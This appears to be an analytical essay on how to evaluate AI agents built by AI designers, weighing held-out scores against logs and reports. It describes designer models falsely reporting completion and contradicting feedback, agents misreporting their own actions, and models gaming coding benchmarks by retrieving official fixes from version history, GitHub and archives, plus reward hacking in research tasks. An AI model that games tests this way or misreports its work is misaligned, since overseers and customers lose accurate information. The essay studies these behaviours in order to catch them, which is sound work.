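The largest improvements in AI4AI-Bench don't yet show this. The submissions with perfect scores in the puzzle game replaced reinforcement learning with imitation. They generated many boards, labelled each step with the best move and trained the model to copy it. This is sensible, but it works only where a program can already compute the best move.

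In the task of removing weights from a language model, designers cut the perplexity from 53.4 to about 13. One of the best submissions did this by adding two stages of further training to a method that originally had none. Some of its gain therefore comes from extra computation, whereas a better algorithm would have to reach a lower perplexity with the same amount of computation.

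## Should the evaluation score the built agent or the designer's report?

A finished run leaves the built agent, a record of how the designer made it, and the designer's closing report. The Meta-Agent Challenge and AgentSWE both rank designers by running the built agent on unseen cases. Some evaluators argue that such a score means little until somebody has read the record. Some work, such as open-ended research, produces nothing to run on held-out cases, so the evaluation has to rely on an expert's opinion of a written report.

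### The case for scoring only what the agent does

People who order an agent want it to do their next job, so the most direct test is to give it jobs it hasn't seen. Reading the designer's report or the agent's code takes less work, but AgentSWE suggests that neither predicts performance well, so reading them probably can't replace many of the test runs.

Wang and colleagues compared each designer's final report with the actions in its log, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received.

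| | Creation | Optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 50 | 25 |
| Runs with a final report | 42 | 19 |
| Reports claiming completion | 23 | 17 |
| Completion reports that contradict the record | 6 | 3 |
| Reports admitting partial completion or failure | 19 | 2 |
| Such admissions that contradict the record | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion were false, compared with none of the 21 that admitted a shortfall. If reports in both groups were equally likely to be false, the chance that all nine false reports would be completion claims is less than 2%. An admission of failure therefore seems more trustworthy than a claim of success, though a report that admits failure also makes fewer claims of success that could be false.

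In four of the six false creation reports, the designer vouched for code that had never run in its final form. In the other two, the designer contradicted feedback or checks it had already seen. For example, Qwen3.6 reported that its web-research agent was complete and validated and that all its citations resolved. One round earlier, the judge had scored both development cases 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations.

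Some false statements did not make the agent look better. In its report on PinchBench, the set of office tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, when one of them had scored 36 and 22. The same report left out four tasks on which the delivered version did much worse than before. GPT-5.5 described changes to its desktop agent that existed only in a later version, which the selection rule had discarded. That could easily be an honest mistake, because the development scores determine which version counts.

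The true reports are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rely on them. Only three of the 50 creation runs produced an agent that scored above 50, so at least 20 of the 23 completion reports came with an agent that scored 50 or less. That includes at least 14 of the 17 completion reports that didn't contradict the record. Such a report may describe the development tests truthfully, but a customer who reads "complete" will expect more than that.

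Code review was no better at identifying the agents that failed. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade the source code of all 50 created agents out of 100 without running them. Mechanisms that cover the request carried the most marks, 20, and the rest were for qualities such as safety, error recovery and ease of maintenance. Excluding Qwen3.6's agents, which were worst on both measures, the 12 that scored zero on held-out cases averaged 44.2 in code review, and the other 28 averaged 45.8.

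For one pair of agents, the review scores were a poor guide to held-out performance. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each built an agent for repairing bugs. The review gave both agents' code a 50, but on held-out cases GPT-5.5's agent scored 0 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's scored 60.

This was a single reading by one model, so it doesn't show that an experienced engineer would do as badly. But some of the faults are hard to spot by reading. Wang and colleagues had traces for 270 held-out runs of the created agents, and 157 of those runs (58.1%) failed a validity gate, nearly all because the agent exited with an error or ran out of time. In nearly half of the failed runs, the agent crashed within the first second. Some agents couldn't parse their input, and others tried to install software in a folder that the evaluation had made read-only.

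### Agents that run but do no work

Wang and colleagues use the term "hollow runtime" for code that looks complete but does no work when it runs. In the editing tasks, such code often failed without any visible error. In 28 of the 33 editing runs that delivered something, part of the new capability was missing, never called or only partly carried out.

One delivery for OpenWiki, a tool that documents software, passed every validity gate and reported its run as complete, but it had left four of the five required kinds of output empty on every held-out case. An edited version of OpenClaw, another agent product, made 53 calls through its new code for handing over conversations. The product rejected all 53, but the run still passed the gates.

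The built agents also misreported their own work. In 13 of the 33 editing deliveries, the agent's own logs or saved state contradicted the outcome it reported on at least one held-out case. One edited version of OpenHands reported that it had applied a change to the workspace exactly once, but the log showed it had applied nothing, and a file the change should have added was missing.

Each delivery ran on six cases, and one contradiction was enough to count it. The 13 deliveries counted are 39% of the total, but the agents could have misreported in as few as 7% of the 198 runs. Even that rate would be a serious fault in a product whose users can't see its logs.

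These cases show that an evaluator can't score what an agent does by asking the agent. For the OpenHands task, Wang and colleagues keep a separate ledger of what actually changed. It also catches failures that a check of the final state would miss. After a user cancelled a job, the version that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited still displayed the job as cancelled, as it should. But it had accepted 80 late messages that it was supposed to reject, and each had altered its records. (In this case the agent's own report did mention the late messages.)

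Scoring only the built agent still requires a record of the test run, but not of the design work. The evaluator never has to decide whether the designer worked well or honestly.

### What a score leaves out

Gemini 3.1 Pro built three software-repair agents in the Meta-Agent Challenge. They fixed 117, 116 and 62 of the 250 held-out bugs. The auditing agent flagged one of the three runs for cheating, the one that produced the highest-scoring agent. The scores gave no reason to suspect that run, and a customer choosing by score would have picked its agent.

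Lu and colleagues report that no flagged run inflated its held-out score, but they don't describe what Gemini did in this run. If they are right, the agent may be as good as its score suggests. The designer would still have tried to break the rules, which matters to anyone deciding whether to give that designer another job with access to real systems.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, argue more broadly that results alone are no longer enough. At Poolside, the company where they work on coding models, the score of a model in training jumped by 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over one weekend, to about 64%, which would have topped the leaderboard. No other benchmark showed a similar jump, so they read the logs.

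The model had been finding the official fixes in the project's version history, which the benchmark's creators had left in the workspace. When Adams and colleagues removed the history, agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When the researchers blocked GitHub, agents searched package registries and web archives for other copies of the code, but didn't always find them.

Someone who favours scoring only the result could reply that each of these was a fault in the test, and that if an agent cannot access the held-out answer, nobody has to check whether it looked for it. Adams and colleagues answer that many realistic tasks need the web, and that users want agents that search it well. An agent with network access may be able to find a copy of a public solution.

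In the science task of the Meta-Agent Challenge, the built agent can search the web during the final test, and the test questions are public. An agent that found the questions with their answers would get a high score without doing any science. Keeping the held-out set from the designer wouldn't prevent this.

Good tests of the output can also miss gaming. Shetty and Jain (2025) run GSO, a benchmark in which models try to make real programs faster. They found that up to 30% of a model's attempts were reward hacks that the correctness tests had missed.

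But a record of cheating doesn't show how much of the score is undeserved. In an audit for the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 Max had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. The model scored 87.1%, so about 55 of those points came from retrieved fixes. When Cursor hid the version history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%. The model could apparently solve most of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

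The record and the score therefore provide different information. An evaluator who read only the record might have thrown out nearly two-thirds of the successes, and the score alone would have overstated the model's ability by about 14 points. Getting the more useful number required a second run with the shortcut closed.

Such a rerun is usually easier in agent design, because the frozen agent still exists. If an auditor finds that it calls a forbidden model, the evaluators can block those calls and test it again without repeating the 12 hours of design. This would also have been a good way to find out how good the flagged Gemini agent was. But if the designer has seen the held-out answers and built them into the agent, the evaluators need new cases.

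A score also covers only the behavior that the test cases exercise. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) shows that an agent that modifies itself can carry flaws that its benchmark doesn't reveal.

### How far should an evaluator judge the process?

Checking the record for broken rules is different from rewarding good working habits, such as frequent testing. Frequent testing barely predicted success in the Meta-Agent Challenge, and designers that knew it was rewarded would have a reason to run tests just to score higher.

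It can be hard to tell whether an agent has broken the rules. In one command-line task involving an image-rendering program, an agent searched the web for similar problems and found a well-known small renderer that had inspired the task. The renderer wasn't the answer, and reusing ideas from solved problems is a normal part of engineering. Adams and colleagues concluded that they couldn't simply dismiss this as cheating.

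They recommend stating in the instructions what counts as cheating. In their early tests, this reduced cheating but did not end it. An explicit ban also lets an evaluator fairly penalise an agent that copies a solution, because the agent has clearly broken a rule.

Adams and colleagues also use model judges to look for known kinds of cheating, and they acknowledge that these judges can't catch kinds nobody has described. People at Poolside therefore keep reading samples of the logs themselves. This takes a lot of work, but the auditing agents in current agent-design tests have the same limitation as the judges, and a sudden jump in the score on one benchmark is an easy way to decide which logs to read first.

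The record is useful even when nobody has cheated, because very different failures can all score zero. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash rebuild all ten creation agents with more time per case, and 20 of the 60 held-out runs still produced no valid result. In six, the agent rejected its input before calling a model. Five bug-repair runs got stuck in loops, and five theorem-proving runs ended without a finished proof. In the original creation runs, many agents had failed because their own check rejected their output and they reported the failure. A user would much prefer a reported failure to a confident wrong answer, but both can score zero.

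### When there is nothing to run

Held-out cases suit work with a clear result, such as fixing a bug. Research is harder to test this way because someone has to judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment tests it and whether the conclusion follows. A benchmark could reduce these judgements to a score, but the designer would then optimise for that score. Human researchers have the same problem and deal with it by writing papers for other experts to criticise.

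Evaluators also need to read parts of an agent's design. In the study by Ma and colleagues, agents passed the tests without building a working library, and anyone who opened the files could have seen what was missing. Reading seems to work better for noticing what is missing than for predicting whether complicated code will run.

The best argument for expert review is that experts can reject work that looks finished. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had AI agents investigate unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A test that checked only whether the experiments ran would have missed this.

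Two results are far too few to show how often AI-run research fails, or how reliably experts would agree about it. The original authors know their subject unusually well, so they are good at finding mistakes, but they might judge a different approach too harshly because they have already chosen their own. A second group of experts, who didn't know whether a person or an AI had done the work, would help separate the original authors' expertise from their possible bias.

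Expert review has a more basic weakness if the experts see only the report, because the designer then chooses the evidence. An expert who read Qwen3.6's claim about its citations would have had no reason to doubt it without seeing the citations or the earlier feedback. Reviewers also need the files and logs, and enough time to check the most important claims.

Evaluators can also ask for something that runs, even when running it can't settle the whole question. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found unprompted reward hacking in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks, where a result can rest largely on claims. The rate was 2.9% on tasks that require a working artefact. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so the requirement may not explain the whole gap.

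For a research result, the runnable part could be code that recomputes the main numbers from the original data. The reruns in AI4AI-Bench already do this for training methods. Because rerunning the code can't establish whether the numbers support the conclusion, the experts could spend their time judging that.

### Can a model grade the built agent?

The case for scoring behaviour is weaker if the score is a judge's opinion. In AgentSWE's creation tasks, the judge is GPT-5.6 Sol, which also drafted the tasks and competed as a designer. The editing tasks have a similar conflict of interest, since the judge is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and two of the five designers are DeepSeek models.

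Favouritism by the judge can't explain the low creation scores. The validity gates are fixed rules applied without a judge, and 58.1% of the traced runs scored zero under them. Even if the judge had given every other run 100, the average would have been 41.9.

The ranking of the designers is less secure, because GPT-5.6 Sol was both a designer and the judge. The creation scores show no obvious sign of self-preference. GPT-5.6 Sol's agents averaged 13.7, behind those of both DeepSeek models, though they might have scored lower still under another judge. When GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the source code, it gave its own the highest average (48.6, against 43.5 to 45.2 for the next three designers). Its code may have been better written, but the judge may also have given higher scores to code that resembled its own.

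A second judge from another company could regrade the same outputs, which would be much cheaper than building the agents again. If the ranking changed, people could grade a sample of the runs on which the judges disagreed. *AgentSWE* reports no such comparison. Its repeated builds did use a different judge, but Wang and colleagues changed the runtime model at the same time, so those results don't isolate the judge's effect.

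Removing the model judge doesn't guarantee a correct score. OpenAI reviewed SWE-bench Pro, which grades with ordinary software tests, and estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 27.4% of the tasks, and human reviewers found problems in 34.1%. Some tests reject correct work because they require details missing from the instructions, while others check too little and accept incomplete work.

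Tests that are too strict also complicate the audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max. If a test requires details specific to the official fix, an agent that copies that fix will pass, but one that writes a different correct fix may fail. Some of the 14 points the model lost without access to the fixes could therefore be due to bad tests rather than a lack of ability.

A faulty test or a biased judge is easier to correct than an unsupported report, because other people can inspect the test or judge, fix it and score the same frozen agent again.

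### Giving the report its own score

A false report can do harm even if the evaluator ignores it. Customers read the designer's closing message before they try the agent on their own work. If the message falsely says the agent is fully tested, they may start using it for something important.

It would therefore make sense to measure the accuracy of reports and publish it next to the agent's score. The counts by Wang and colleagues are a start, but they depend partly on model judgement too, because AI agents proposed the labels and the researchers reviewed the results. The counts also record only whether a report contradicts the evidence, so they can miss reports that are too vague to contradict it.

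A fixed form would make it harder for the designer to be vague. The designer would have to state which version it is delivering, which cases that version ran on, what it scored and which known faults remain. An ordinary program could check most of these answers. It could, for example, compare a hash of the delivered files with a hash of the last version that ran, and mark the delivery as untested if they differ. This check would probably have exposed most of the four creation reports in which the designer vouched for code that had never run in its final form.

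The designer could also predict how well its agent will do on unseen cases. Suppose it predicts a score of $p$ between 0 and 1, and the agent then scores $S$. A penalty of $(p - S)^2$ rewards an honest prediction, because its expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p - S)^2\right] = (p - \mu)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(S),$$

where $\mu$ is the score the agent gets on average. The designer can't change the variance by changing its prediction, so its best choice is to predict $\mu$.

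Qwen3.6's hard-coded database agent scored 96 in development and zero on held-out cases. A designer that predicted 0.96 for the held-out score would have received a penalty of 0.92, out of a maximum of 1. If it had recognised the weakness and predicted 0.1, the penalty would have been 0.01.

The designer's honesty score has to stay separate from the built agent's score. A designer could deliver a program that does nothing, predict that it will score zero, and get a perfect honesty score. Adding the two scores together would reward the designer for that.

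The evaluation should, however, score the built agent's own reports, because they are part of what the customer is buying. An agent that says it has saved a file when it hasn't should lose points. Wang and colleagues give honest reporting 10 of the 100 points in the OpenHands task, and warn the agent that a false claim will score worse than an admission of failure. Ten points may be too few for an agent that works unattended, since its user might not discover a missing file for weeks.
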